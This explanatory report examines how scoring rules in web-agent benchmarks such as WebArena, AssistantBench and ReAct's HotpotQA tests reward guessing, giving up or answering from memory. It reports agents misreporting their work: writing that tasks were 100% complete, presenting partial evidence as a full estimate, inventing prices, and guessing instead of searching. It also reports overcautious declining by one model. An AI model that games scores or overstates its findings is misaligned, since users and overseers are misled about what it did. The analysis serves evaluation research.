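In the worst setting, the evaluator marked as failures almost a quarter of the runs that reviewers judged successful. Some replies were correct but were in the wrong format, included harmless extra text, or followed a different order from the gold answer when the user hadn't asked for any order. In other runs, the agent had made the requested change to the site, but the final check didn't detect it.

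Not everyone would accept all of these corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes, then made several malformed attempts to submit it, and the run counted as an execution error. Gan and colleagues present this as successful browsing that the evaluator failed to recognise. But Zhu and colleagues treat ignoring a required format as a real failure, and an agent that can't reliably submit its answer would be a nuisance in practice. The error reflects the agent's control of its tools more than its ability to find a driving time.

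The two audits also treat extra text differently. Zhu and colleagues fault must_include for ignoring it, while Gan and colleagues restore points that agents lost because of it. Both positions are reasonable, because a polite sentence around the right name is harmless but a list of every customer is not. These cases are hard to distinguish by comparing strings alone.

Scoring errors can also distort comparisons between settings. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps lowered the automatic score from 49 to 43 tasks but lowered the reviewed score only from 58 to 57. A developer using the automatic score would conclude that the extra steps had hurt the agent, but most of the drop occurred because the evaluator missed more successes. Longer runs may give an agent more chances to reach the right result and then end in a way the evaluator doesn't recognise. With guidance, both scores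 rose by two tasks. Each setting had only one run per task, and Gan and colleagues caution that the two step limits are not directly comparable, so this example doesn't show how often such distortions occur.

The guidance is another example. At 15 steps, it had no effect on the automatic score but added three tasks to the reviewed score. At 25 steps, it added eight tasks to the automatic score and six to the reviewed score. Neither reviewed gain is statistically significant.

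Reviewers did not check runs that the evaluator had passed, so the audit corrected only false negatives. Agents kept any points they got for empty replies or lucky guesses, and the reviewed score could never be lower than the automatic one. If the 2025 audit's figures are percentage points, its largest overstatement (5.2) is close to the smallest correction here (5.45), so the two kinds of error might nearly cancel out in some settings. The average would then look right even though individual tasks still had the wrong result. However, the audits used different agents and sets of tasks, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

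Most failures were real. In the highest-scoring setting, reviewers overturned 12 of the evaluator's 114 failure verdicts. Of the other 102 runs, 32 failed mainly because the agent kept scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 13, the agent ran out of steps before reaching the right page, and in another 13 it answered before it had the evidence. Only three were unsupported guesses. In seven of the 102 runs, the agent had recorded in its memory that the task was 100% complete, which supports the reviewers' decision not to rely on such claims.

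### Stricter checks

ServiceNow, a business software company, released a revised version of the benchmark called WebArena-Verified. Its paper, *WebArena Verified*, describes an audit of all 812 tasks that repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. The revision reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent the paper evaluates. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 of the revised tasks, and an agent that combined web search with a browser passed 74% of them.

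The new version uses neither must_include nor an LLM judge. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that an agent must reply in a fixed structure with separate fields for the type of task (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), the outcome and any data it retrieved. The evaluator then normalises each value according to its kind. For a question about monthly orders, "Jan" and "January" are treated as the same month, and the order counts must match the gold values. This removes many disputes over wording without an LLM judge. A customer list no longer passes as the answer to a question about one customer, because the evaluator compares the structured data as a whole.

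For many tasks, the evaluator also checks a log of the traffic between the browser and the site, which records the pages the agent opened and the changes it submitted. The documentation gives an example of an agent that misunderstands a request for data and only opens the right page. The original benchmark checked only the page and passed this agent, but the new version fails it for reporting the wrong type of task.

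*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with 600 tasks in each language. It uses a stricter version of must_include, in which a reply passes if it contains an expected value and none of the wrong alternatives that the task explicitly excludes. The rule is meant to stop ambiguous and hedged replies. In the phone number example, a task could exclude the names of other customers, and the full list would then fail.

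This works only for alternatives that someone thought to exclude, and it can cause a careful answer to fail. Suppose the rule excludes "Samantha Jones" and an agent replies, "Sean Miller. Samantha Jones has a similar number, but the last digit differs." The reply is correct and explains a likely confusion, but it fails because it contains the excluded name. An agent that gives only the name passes, so, as with token F1, the safest reply leaves out what else the agent learned.

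LoWAgent closes the gap in WebArena's original checks of changes to a site. It checks whether database records exist and hold the right values, and for tasks that imply a single change, it also checks that the agent changed nothing else.

### Whether "N/A" still pays

LoWAgent still uses "N/A" as the gold answer for impossible tasks, so an agent can pass them without visiting the site. Because "N/A" is the same in all five languages, an agent that can't read Amharic can still pass these tasks, which matters when scores are low. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 40.9% in English and 6.4% in Amharic. If "N/A" tasks were as common as in WebArena, answering "N/A" every time would score 4.4%. Reporting results for impossible tasks separately would show how much of the 6.4% reflects understanding of the Amharic sites.

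WebArena-Verified makes the shortcut harder. An empty reply no longer has the required structure, and ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* replaces "N/A" with specific error codes. According to ServiceNow's *Agent Response*, NOT_FOUND_ERROR means that a search matched nothing and ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR means that the platform doesn't support the action. Other codes cover missing permission, invalid data and unknown errors. An agent that sends the same code every time passes only the impossible tasks for which that code is right.

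But an agent can often guess the code from the request. If the user asks for a phone number and there isn't one, the likely code is NOT_FOUND_ERROR. If the user asks for a change that can't be made, the likely codes are the ones for unsupported actions and missing permission. The traffic log doesn't always catch a guess, because retrieval tasks may not need any network check, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*. An agent could then pass by reporting that it found nothing, without having searched. The specific codes also create a new way to fail. An agent that finds that a user can't delete a project may confuse a lack of permission with a missing function, and it then gets no credit for recognising that the task was impossible.

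With so few impossible tasks, giving up on everything is now a poor strategy. It would earn at most about 4% on WebArena, compared with the 74% that Kim and colleagues report on the revised version. Giving up as a last resort can still pay. Suppose 4.4% of tasks are impossible and an agent finds an answer to three quarters of the feasible ones but never to an impossible one. When it comes back with nothing, the chance that the task was impossible is

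0.044 / (0.044 + 0.956 × 0.25) = 0.16.

Answering "N/A" is then wrong about five times out of six, but it still raises the expected score because wrong answers lose no points. An agent that always did this would earn all 4.4 points for impossible tasks but would tell many users that feasible requests could not be met.

WebArena-Verified at least lets an agent distinguish the two situations. UNKNOWN_ERROR seems the natural code for an agent that has failed without finding out why. But if few tasks have it as the gold status, an agent trying to maximise its score should send NOT_FOUND_ERROR instead, claiming more than it knows. Benchmarks could make this visible by reporting how often an agent calls a feasible task impossible. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did so on 54.9% of feasible tasks, a problem that was not visible in its total score.

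## Why guessing from memory beat browsing on AssistantBench

On WebArena, an agent can earn points by giving up. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), which tests research on the open web, instead encourages agents to attempt every task, because each one has an answer and a blank reply always scores zero. In the original experiments, a closed-book model, which answers from memory without web access, scored twice as high as an agent that browsed.

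### The tasks and their partial credit

AssistantBench has 214 tasks based on real questions. Eighteen participants shared time-consuming searches they had recently done, crowdworkers wrote variations on them, and 35 specialists in fields such as biology and geography contributed questions from their work. The answers come from more than 525 pages on 258 websites. One task asks which gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York have fitness classes before 7am. A person would find the gyms on a map and check each one's timetable.

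For text answers, the scorer uses token F1. For numbers, it uses the ratio between the agent's answer and the gold answer:

score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller))

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its statement that the score reaches zero at an order of magnitude implies base 10. If the correct answer is 120 and the agent guesses 200, it scores 1 − log₁₀(200/120) = 0.78. An answer off by a factor of two scores 0.70, and one off by a factor of five scores 0.30.

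A model can therefore score well with very little knowledge. Suppose it can estimate an answer only to within a factor of three, and its guesses are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a third of the correct value and three times that value. Its average score is 1 − log₁₀(3)/2 ≈ 0.76.

One task is to find the lowest price of a single-family house sold in Queen Anne, a Seattle neighbourhood, in January 2023, and the gold answer is $1,010,000. As an example of a failed search, Yoran and colleagues show a result with the neighbourhood's median price in April 2024, $1.0 million. Both the statistic and the year are wrong, but an agent that submitted this figure would score 0.996 if the scorer reads the gold answer as a number.

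Some tasks require an answer with several fields, such as the cheapest carrier among FedEx, DHL and USPS for mailing a DVD from Hartford to Colombia, and its price. The scorer marks each field separately and combines the marks into an F1 score. The gold answer is USPS at $41.75, so an agent that guessed USPS and $20 would get 1 for the carrier and 0.68 for the price, or 0.84 overall.

### The 2024 results

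Yoran and colleagues ran their systems on 181 test tasks using GPT-4 Turbo, an April 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. They compared closed-book models, models with Google Search, an existing web agent called SeeAct, and SPA, their version of SeeAct with planning and memory added. They reported accuracy (the average score over all tasks), answer rate, precision on attempted tasks and the share of exact matches.

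| System | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision on attempted tasks | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no example | 16.3 | 53.3% | 30.5 | 6.0% |
| Closed-book, one example | 22.2 | 89.1% | 25.0 | 8.2% |
| Google Search, one example | 10.6 | 48.3% | 22.3 | 3.8% |
| SeeAct | 4.2 | 20.0% | 19.6 | 2.3% |
| SPA | 11.0 | 38.8% | 29.0 | 5.5% |
| SPA, then closed-book | 25.2 | 91.3% | 27.5 | 9.9% |

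Because an unanswered question scores zero, accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the precision. This gives 0.891 × 25.0 = 22.3 for the closed-book model with one example and 0.388 × 29.0 = 11.3 for SPA, both close to the published figures. SPA had slightly higher precision but answered fewer than half as many questions. At that answer rate, it would have needed a precision of 57 to match the closed-book model's accuracy.

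The closed-book prompt includes an example question about which of the Beckhams has more Instagram followers, answered by recalling both follower counts from memory. Adding this example raised the answer rate by 35.8 percentage points and accuracy by 5.9 points, but lowered precision. If the answers the model would have given anyway stayed equally good, the extra answers averaged only about 16 points each. They still raised accuracy because unanswered questions score zero.

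The prompts for the other systems all instructed the model to return an empty string if it found no answer, but the search prompts also required this when the model was unsure. That probably affected how often the systems answered, so some of the gap between memory and search may come from the instructions.

Partial credit accounts for 14 of the closed-book model's 22.2 points and half of SPA's 11. The closed-book model also led on exact matches, by about five tasks, so partial credit explains only part of its lead. SPA was exactly right on about 14% of the tasks it answered, and the closed-book model on about 9%.

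### Failed browsing and invented facts

SPA's low score is fair because it often failed at browsing, and the error analysis doesn't suggest that it lost points for caution. On the 33 development tasks, 80% of SPA's errors were missing answers. The most common cause was taking a wrong route through the web, sometimes scrolling up and down the same page in a loop. In other cases, it couldn't operate a page or it crashed. Runs of more than 15 actions had an accuracy close to zero.

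The closed-book model's points are harder to defend. Of its wrong answers, 85% relied on invented facts and the other 15% on outdated ones. In one task, a family wants to know how much it would save with annual passes to the Seattle Children's Museum. The model made up prices of $12 for a daily ticket and $135 for a family pass, then used them to calculate the saving. A saving calculated from invented prices can easily fall within a factor of two of the real one.

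Token F1 can give just as much credit for a wrong answer. One question asked for the highest-rated Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the US. The model answered *Casino Royale*, which was no longer available, and scored 0. The gold answer is *Glass Onion: A Knives Out Mystery*. If the model had answered *Knives Out*, another film it considered, it would have scored 0.57 for a different film in the same series.

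Yoran and colleagues also classed a test task as hard if neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.5 on it from memory. On the 116 hard tasks, out of 181, SPA scored 9.1 and the closed-book model 4.2. This comparison favours SPA because the definition selects tasks on which the models did badly from memory. About 88% of the closed-book model's total score came from the other 65 tasks, where at least one of the two models could earn half the credit or more without browsing.

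### Guessing when the browser finds nothing

The best system tried SPA first and used the closed-book model's answer when SPA returned nothing. Its accuracy was the highest, at 25.2, because replacing a blank with a guess can't lower the score. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent lacks information it needs, guessing has at least as high an expected score as stopping to ask under most current scoring rules.

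The fallback answered another 52.5% of the tasks and added 14.2 points, so its guesses averaged about 27 points each, almost as much as the answers SPA had found by browsing. SPA and the fallback together scored only 3.0 points higher than the closed-book model alone. SPA cost $2.47 per task, about 350 times as much as answering from memory.

This kind of fallback could be useful, because someone who can't find out what a daycare centre charges may still want a rough idea, as long as they know it is a guess. The benchmark gives no credit for labelling an answer as a guess, and token F1 penalises the extra words in a text answer.

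Yoran and colleagues ran the same systems on part of FanoutQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. One is about the Human Development Index rankings of the countries that joined NATO after 2005. The closed-book model answered all 31 tasks and scored 40.9, but got none exactly right. SPA answered 61.3% of them and scored 30.0, with three exactly right (9.7%).

Yoran and colleagues removed the tasks on which the closed-book model scored above 0.5, so its zero doesn't show that it had no relevant knowledge. Its 40.9 was close to the highest score it could get. It still came first because of partial credit. A model that names Albania from memory as one of the countries gets full marks for the name, and if it guesses 50th place instead of 67th, it gets 0.87 for the ranking.

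### Later runs with and without a browser

In March 2025, *AssistantBench* from Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, repeated the comparison on the 33 development tasks, whose answers are public. GPT-4o scored about 30 to 31% from memory and 20.1% with a browser and search. This time the answer rate can't explain the gap, because the browsing agent answered more tasks (93.9%) than the closed-book model (87.9%). Browsing led to worse answers, with precision of about 21%, compared with 34 to 35% without the browser. The scoring rule may have contributed by rewarding rough estimates, but the agent also seems to have done poor research.

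The same tests show how strongly the prompt affects a closed-book score. On these 33 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo had answered 41.2% and scored 15.3 with the original no-example prompt. With a rewritten prompt, it answered 84.8% and scored 26.5. Inspect Evals attributes the higher answer rate to the prompt and doesn't treat it as a problem, because the score went up.

### What HAL found in the transcripts

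The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton-led project that runs many models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. For AssistantBench, they ran the 33 public tasks with one scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around a model), called Browser-Use. They also used a language model to search the transcripts for specific behaviours.

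Some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Kapoor and colleagues don't report the size of this gain, but they do report how often agents answered without all the evidence. One agent, for example, found the closest bar to a museum and said that it was wheelchair accessible without checking. A language model flagged 67% of unsuccessful answers and 45% of successful ones for incomplete evidence. People who checked 49 of the flagged runs agreed with 87% of the flags. If the flags on successful runs were equally reliable, close to 40% of the successes rested on incomplete evidence. An answer counted as successful in this analysis if it scored at least 0.75, so a guess of 200 for a true value of 120 would have qualified. Agents that checked their findings against a second source did succeed more often.

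In one example from the appendix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed snowfall data for ten years, found it for only some of them, and presented the result as an estimate for the whole period. In another, a review site blocked o4-mini, which then answered from "external knowledge".

GPT-4.1 had to identify which of three trading cards had lost the most value. It found that one had fallen from $60 to $2.74 and another from about $7.58 to $3.29, but it had no peak price for the third, whose low was $1.07. It chose the first card, which was a sensible guess because the third would have needed a peak above $58 to change the result. But the final answer didn't mention the missing price, and the scorer would have given no credit for mentioning it.

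### Instructions not to guess

AssistantBench's task prompts include an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure it had enough. Guessing instead of declining could raise an agent's accuracy but not lower it.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% on AssistantBench, although it came first on HAL's test of reproducing scientific papers. Excessive caution may explain some of the low score, but Kapoor and colleagues did not rerun the tasks without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model also did much worse than GPT-5 on GAIA, another benchmark that involves web search, which suggests that it had other difficulties.

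They argue that such instructions belong in the scaffold, not the task. Moving them would make models easier to compare, and an agent that withholds an answer it has good evidence for is making a mistake. But most users would presumably want an agent to follow the instruction. As long as a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, removing the instruction would make the prompt consistent with the scoring, and agents would guess more.

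Even agents that tried to abstain did not always succeed. Under the benchmark's instructions, they should return an empty string when they can't find the answer, but under Browser-Use's, they should write an answer and set a separate success field to "false". The scorer ignored that field and graded the text.

In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold in Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. The best candidate was 784 square feet, but the listings dated from May 2025. On its last permitted step, the agent explained this, said it couldn't confirm the answer, and set success to "false". The scorer treated the explanation as an attempt. The gold answer is 1,148 square feet, so if the scorer compares the two as numbers, the bare reply "784" would have earned 0.83, even though the agent had good reason to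 think that figure was wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues write that these explanations reduced both accuracy and precision. Precision would fall because it counts failed attempts but not blank answers. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, since a proper abstention would also have scored zero.

They also point out that web benchmarks don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that exposes the user's card details online.

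### o3, GPT-5 and the 33 public tasks

OpenAI's o3 came first on HAL's version of AssistantBench with 38.8%, ahead of the newer GPT-5 with 35.2%. In a September 2025 post collected on Princeton University's *Insights* page, HAL researcher Peter Kirgis reported that GPT-5 had higher precision and guessed less often. A ranking by precision would therefore have put GPT-5 first. The post's text gives no figures, but if GPT-5 was more precise and still scored lower, it must have answered fewer than 91% as many tasks as o3, leaving at least four of the 33 unanswered.

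The gap in accuracy is equivalent to little more than one task. If every task were pass or fail, a score near 37% on 33 tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points. Partial credit reduces that somewhat, but each model had only one run, so the models' order could easily be due to chance. Errors in the testing software can also change a close ranking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in HAL's results for the τ-bench airline tasks, which HAL's maintainers confirmed.

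Researchers use the small set because the answers to the other 181 tasks are hidden. To get a score on those, they have to upload predictions to the official leaderboard, according to the documentation for BrowserGym, a toolkit for testing web agents. Because the small set's answers are public, newer models may have seen them in training or be able to find them online.

The leaderboard on Princeton University's *AssistantBench* page lists 15 entries, all of which used a browser. Thirteen of them scored below the 32.4% that GPT-4 Turbo got from memory in the March 2025 tests, though these entries include much newer models. The prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it raises the question of how much the browser contributed even to o3's score. HAL has no closed-book run of o3 to answer it. The ranking dates from 2025 because the team has paused adding new models, according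 to Princeton University's *HAL* page.

### The case for partial credit

There are good arguments for partial credit. In 2024, no system got more than 9.9% of the tasks exactly right, so exact match alone would have shown little difference between them. A near miss can also be useful, for instance to someone who wants a rough idea of the chance of rain in Seattle in early September. Some gold answers also go out of date. An agent that correctly finds today's price for mailing a DVD to Colombia may report a different price from the one recorded in 2024, and it should not get zero for that.

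These arguments support some tolerance, but not necessarily as much as AssistantBench allows. If the score for numbers reached zero at a factor of two instead of ten, the guess of 200 for 120 would score 0.26 instead of 0.78, while a price that had risen by 5% would still score 0.93. A blank answer would still score zero, so an agent would still never lose points by guessing.

The closed-book score is a useful baseline, like the do-nothing score on τ-bench. Running a model from memory on all 33 public tasks cost about $0.20 in the March 2025 tests, whereas HAL's run of Claude Opus 4.1 with a browser cost $385. Publishing both scores for the same model would show what browsing added. The answer rate and precision would also help, but HAL's public table for AssistantBench shows only accuracy and cost.

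## When step-by-step reasoning gets a lower score

On AssistantBench, a model that answered from memory outscored an agent that browsed the web. The paper that introduced ReAct, a method many later agents use, had reported a similar result two years earlier. A ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, such as a search, and reads the result before reasoning again.

### ReAct on HotpotQA

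*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested its method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The experiment gave Google's PaLM-540B a deliberately weak search tool. The model could open a page by name and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence that contained a given string, or submit an answer.

For comparison, they made three more prompts by deleting parts of the worked examples. One had the model search without writing any reasoning (acting only), one had it reason without searching (chain-of-thought), and one had it answer immediately. They ran the same four prompts on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

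| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 1.3 points below direct answering. Searching lowered the score, while written reasoning raised it slightly, with or without search. On FEVER, searching helped.

When a method that reasons step by step scores lower than a simpler one, the scorer may be rejecting correct answers because of their form. Alternatively, the reasoning may have gone wrong, or the simpler method may have gained points by giving a null or common answer that happened to match.

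To find the cause, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand. They sampled 50 runs marked correct under exact match and 50 marked incorrect from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought.

| Finding | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Failures: right answer that did not match the gold answer | 29% | 28% |
| Failures: faulty reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Failures: search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
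| Failures: invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Successes that rested on invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |

If these shares hold for the whole benchmark, counting the mismatched answers as correct would raise ReAct from 27.4 to about 48.5 and chain-of-thought from 29.4 to about 49.2. Exact match would then have missed over 40% of the right answers, with almost the same effect on both methods, so answer format wouldn't explain the gap between them. Also excluding the successes that relied on invented material would put ReAct ahead, at about 47 to 45. With samples of 50, each estimate has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

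Yao and colleagues also found that some gold answers in HotpotQA may be out of date. On such a question, a model that remembers the old answer scores higher than an agent that looks up the current one.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

Mismatched answers distort a comparison only if one method produces more of them than the other. The audit of WebArena-Lite found some sign of such a difference between settings of one agent.

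Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, ran a larger test on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Their baseline is a ReAct-style agent that alternates between reasoning and choosing a paragraph to read. Their method, EIR, also reads paragraphs one by one, but then discards the agent's notes and has the model answer in a fresh call from only the question and the collected text. EIR's token F1 was 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than the baseline's.

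Part of that lead arose because the baseline more often returned output that the scoring program couldn't read as an answer. EIR still led by 3.8 to 30.7 points on questions where both methods gave readable output, so unreadable output can account for a few points but not for a lead of 30.

*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) compared ReAct with an agent that plans all its searches in advance, using exact match on 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero as a ReAct agent and 38% with the plan-first method. With the same ReAct set-up and tools, it scored 52% on trivia questions, so it's hard to believe that it couldn't answer a single NQ-Open query. Enabe attributes the zero to repeated reformulation of searches, but answers in full sentences would also score zero under exact match. Token F1, which gives partial credit,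 would help distinguish between these explanations.

One reply to such worries is that exact match lowers every model's score but doesn't change the ranking. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer some data for this view in *ReactBench*. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to ReAct, has 1,618 questions about diagrams of chemical reactions, scored by exact match. When they used an LLM judge instead, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, rose from 49.7% to 70.1% on questions about tracing a path through a diagram. The ranking of models stayed the same, so they kept exact match as a reproducible lower bound.

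The evidence for a stable ranking is weak. The comparison covers only Qwen2.5-VL models, and the larger versions of one model would probably stay ahead under most scoring rules. Xu and colleagues also relaxed their format requirements when they introduced the judge, so the change of scorer may not explain all of the 20-point rise. On questions about a diagram's overall structure, the judge lowered the same small model's score from 34.7% to 25.3%, so exact match is evidently not always a lower bound.

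A more useful test would compare models that reason at length with models that don't, but Xu and colleagues report only exact match for these models. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 43.1% on the 202 structure questions and the "Instruct" version scored 57.4%, a difference of about 29 questions. The structure questions appear to be multiple choice with one-character answers, which leaves little room for differences in wording. The Thinking version did better at locating elements in a diagram (63.6% against 60.2%), so extra reasoning did not lower scores on every task.

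### Reasoning that goes wrong

Some of the answers that lose points are actually wrong. In one of Diehl and Lim's examples, the agents had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. They read that his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun. An agent that checked each step before taking it made 66 model calls and answered "Lady Anne Neville". An agent using Reflexion, a method that retries after written feedback on its failures, named Humphrey's mother in all five attempts. Exact match correctly gives both answers zero. Token F1 also gives "Lady Anne Neville" zero, but it gives "Eleanor de Bohun" 0.67 because two of its three words match the correct answer, "Mary de Bohun".

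The table shows F1 for four of the methods. The third method uses a single call to read every paragraph supplied with the question and give an answer.

| Model and question set | ReAct-style | Checks each step | Reads everything, one call | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
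| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 48.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 34.8 | 57.8 | 57.5 |

Checking each step took about ten times as many model calls as the ReAct-style baseline and lowered the score in two of the six cases. Reading everything in one call beat the ReAct-style agent in all six, by 8 to 27 points. This differs from the closed-book result on AssistantBench because the single call included all the evidence. An agent on the open web can't read everything in one call and has to choose what to read.

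In a second experiment, the agents had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. EIR's fresh final call raised F1 by 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with the answer the agent had submitted while searching. Diehl and Lim take this as evidence that rereading the same text in a fresh call can correct earlier mistakes. But the final call also runs when the agent has used up its turns without submitting an answer, so some of the gain may come from filling in blanks, as the closed-book fallback did on AssistantBench.

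They also found that EIR gave a wrong answer after reading all the necessary evidence on 18% to 37% of questions. That range is an upper limit on faulty reasoning, because any answer that did not match exactly counted as wrong. The choice of metric can also change which method scores higher. On MuSiQue with Claude Haiku 4.5, EIR was 1.1 points ahead of Reflexion on F1, a difference within the margin of error, while Reflexion was 3.9 points ahead on exact match. Reflexion had an advantage on exact match because the experimenters let it keep trying, up to five times, until its answer exactly matched the gold answer.

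Enabe's results show that reasoning after every search can also help. On HotpotQA, ReAct beat the plan-first agent with three of the four models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.5% with ReAct and 2.0% with the plan-first agent. The second search on these questions often depends on a name found in the first, so the agent can't plan it in advance. The plan-first agent led in 16 of all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but Enabe warns that gaps below about 10 percentage points, or five questions, may be noise. Excluding those smaller gaps, the plan-first agent led in 11 combinations and ReAct in 5.

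Benchmarks that don't compare text produce similar reversals. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, used ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent succeeds only if it completes household tasks. When they moved all the reasoning in the worked examples before the first action, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3% and two versions of GPT-3.5 also improved, but Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%.

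They then replaced the reasoning with a stock phrase with no information about the task. GPT-4 scored 36.6%, still higher than with ReAct's original examples, but Claude Opus dropped to 30%. GPT-4's performance, at least, doesn't seem to have come from the content of the example reasoning.

Training also affects how the methods rank. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller PaLM models on HotpotQA, ReAct scored lowest of the four methods, but it scored highest after they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 runs with correct answers. The scoring rule didn't change, so the models' lack of training in the method must have contributed a good deal to ReAct's earlier low score.

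Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, give mixed results as ReAct agents. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 55 HotpotQA questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 24 correctly, and GPT-4o, a standard model, answered 16. But on a test of calling tools with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.22% and GPT-4o 89.2%. The paper attributes the low score to a tendency to make up data when real results are unavailable. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored 16.22%, and neither model's score changed when it could reflect on its failures and retry. The identical scores suggest a shared problem with the test's format, which may be part of the explanation here too.

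### Whether the simpler method profits from guessing

The remaining possibility is that direct answering scores well because null or common answers are often right. No published comparison seems to isolate this effect on an ordinary benchmark. To isolate it, researchers would have to test direct answering and step-by-step reasoning on the same tasks, report scores separately for tasks with null and non-null gold answers, and include a baseline that always answers null.

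"None" can be a correct answer to a question about a company's customer records. CRMArena tests agents on nine customer-record tasks. On Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard*, GPT-4o averages 54.4% with function calling, where it picks from a list of prepared operations, and 38.2% with ReAct. OpenAI's o1 averages 64.3% with function calling and 57.7% with ReAct.

Those gaps don't show that reasoning lowers scores, because o1 reasons internally under both methods and function calling changes the agent's tools as well as its prompt. On one of the nine tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 4.6% with function calling and 78.5% when it acts without written reasoning. A lucky default answer or a badly suited tool could produce that difference, and the leaderboard's overall averages aren't enough to determine the cause.

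On *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a harder successor, reasoning models instead did consistently better than other models, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce study reveals enterprise AI agents fail 65% of multi-turn tasks*. If default answers were a major source of points, models that reason less should benefit at least some of the time. Leading agents succeed on about 58% of the benchmark's tasks when the request comes in a single message and about 35% when they have to ask for details.

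The closest to direct evidence is a check in ReactBench, where Xu and colleagues removed the diagrams and asked Qwen3-VL the same questions. The Instruct versions still got between 32.9% and 36.5% of the path-tracing questions right, because some of them have only a few plausible answers, but scored below 10% on the structure questions. The Thinking versions noticed that the diagram was missing and declined to answer. Exact match gives no credit for declining, so on the path-tracing questions a model that guessed would outscore one that recognised the diagram was missing. This is an artificial case, though, because none of the questions could be answered properly without the diagram.

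Some of Enabe's scores are below what random guessing would get. On StrategyQA, which has only yes/no questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 36% as a ReAct agent, while guessing would score about 50%. On AQuA-RAT, which has algebra problems with five options, it scored 6.1% with ReAct and 18% with a plan, while guessing would score 20%. To score so far below chance, the ReAct agent must often have failed to submit a usable answer. Enabe mentions the 20% baseline but didn't run a guessing agent on either benchmark.

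The earlier paper *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) scored "Unknown" or a missing answer as 0.5 on questions with two options and as 0 on open-ended ones. A random guess between two options also scores 0.5 on average, so a model loses nothing on average by answering "Unknown" instead of guessing. Under that rule, a program that answered "Unknown" to every StrategyQA question would score 50%, more than GPT-4o-Mini with ReAct.

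### More reasoning effort and more checking

Kapoor and colleagues, who found agents guessing on AssistantBench, also tested whether more reasoning raises accuracy. They ran three Claude models without reasoning and with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and o4-mini at its low and high reasoning settings. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. In their abstract, they describe this as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the finding because the 21 include ties.

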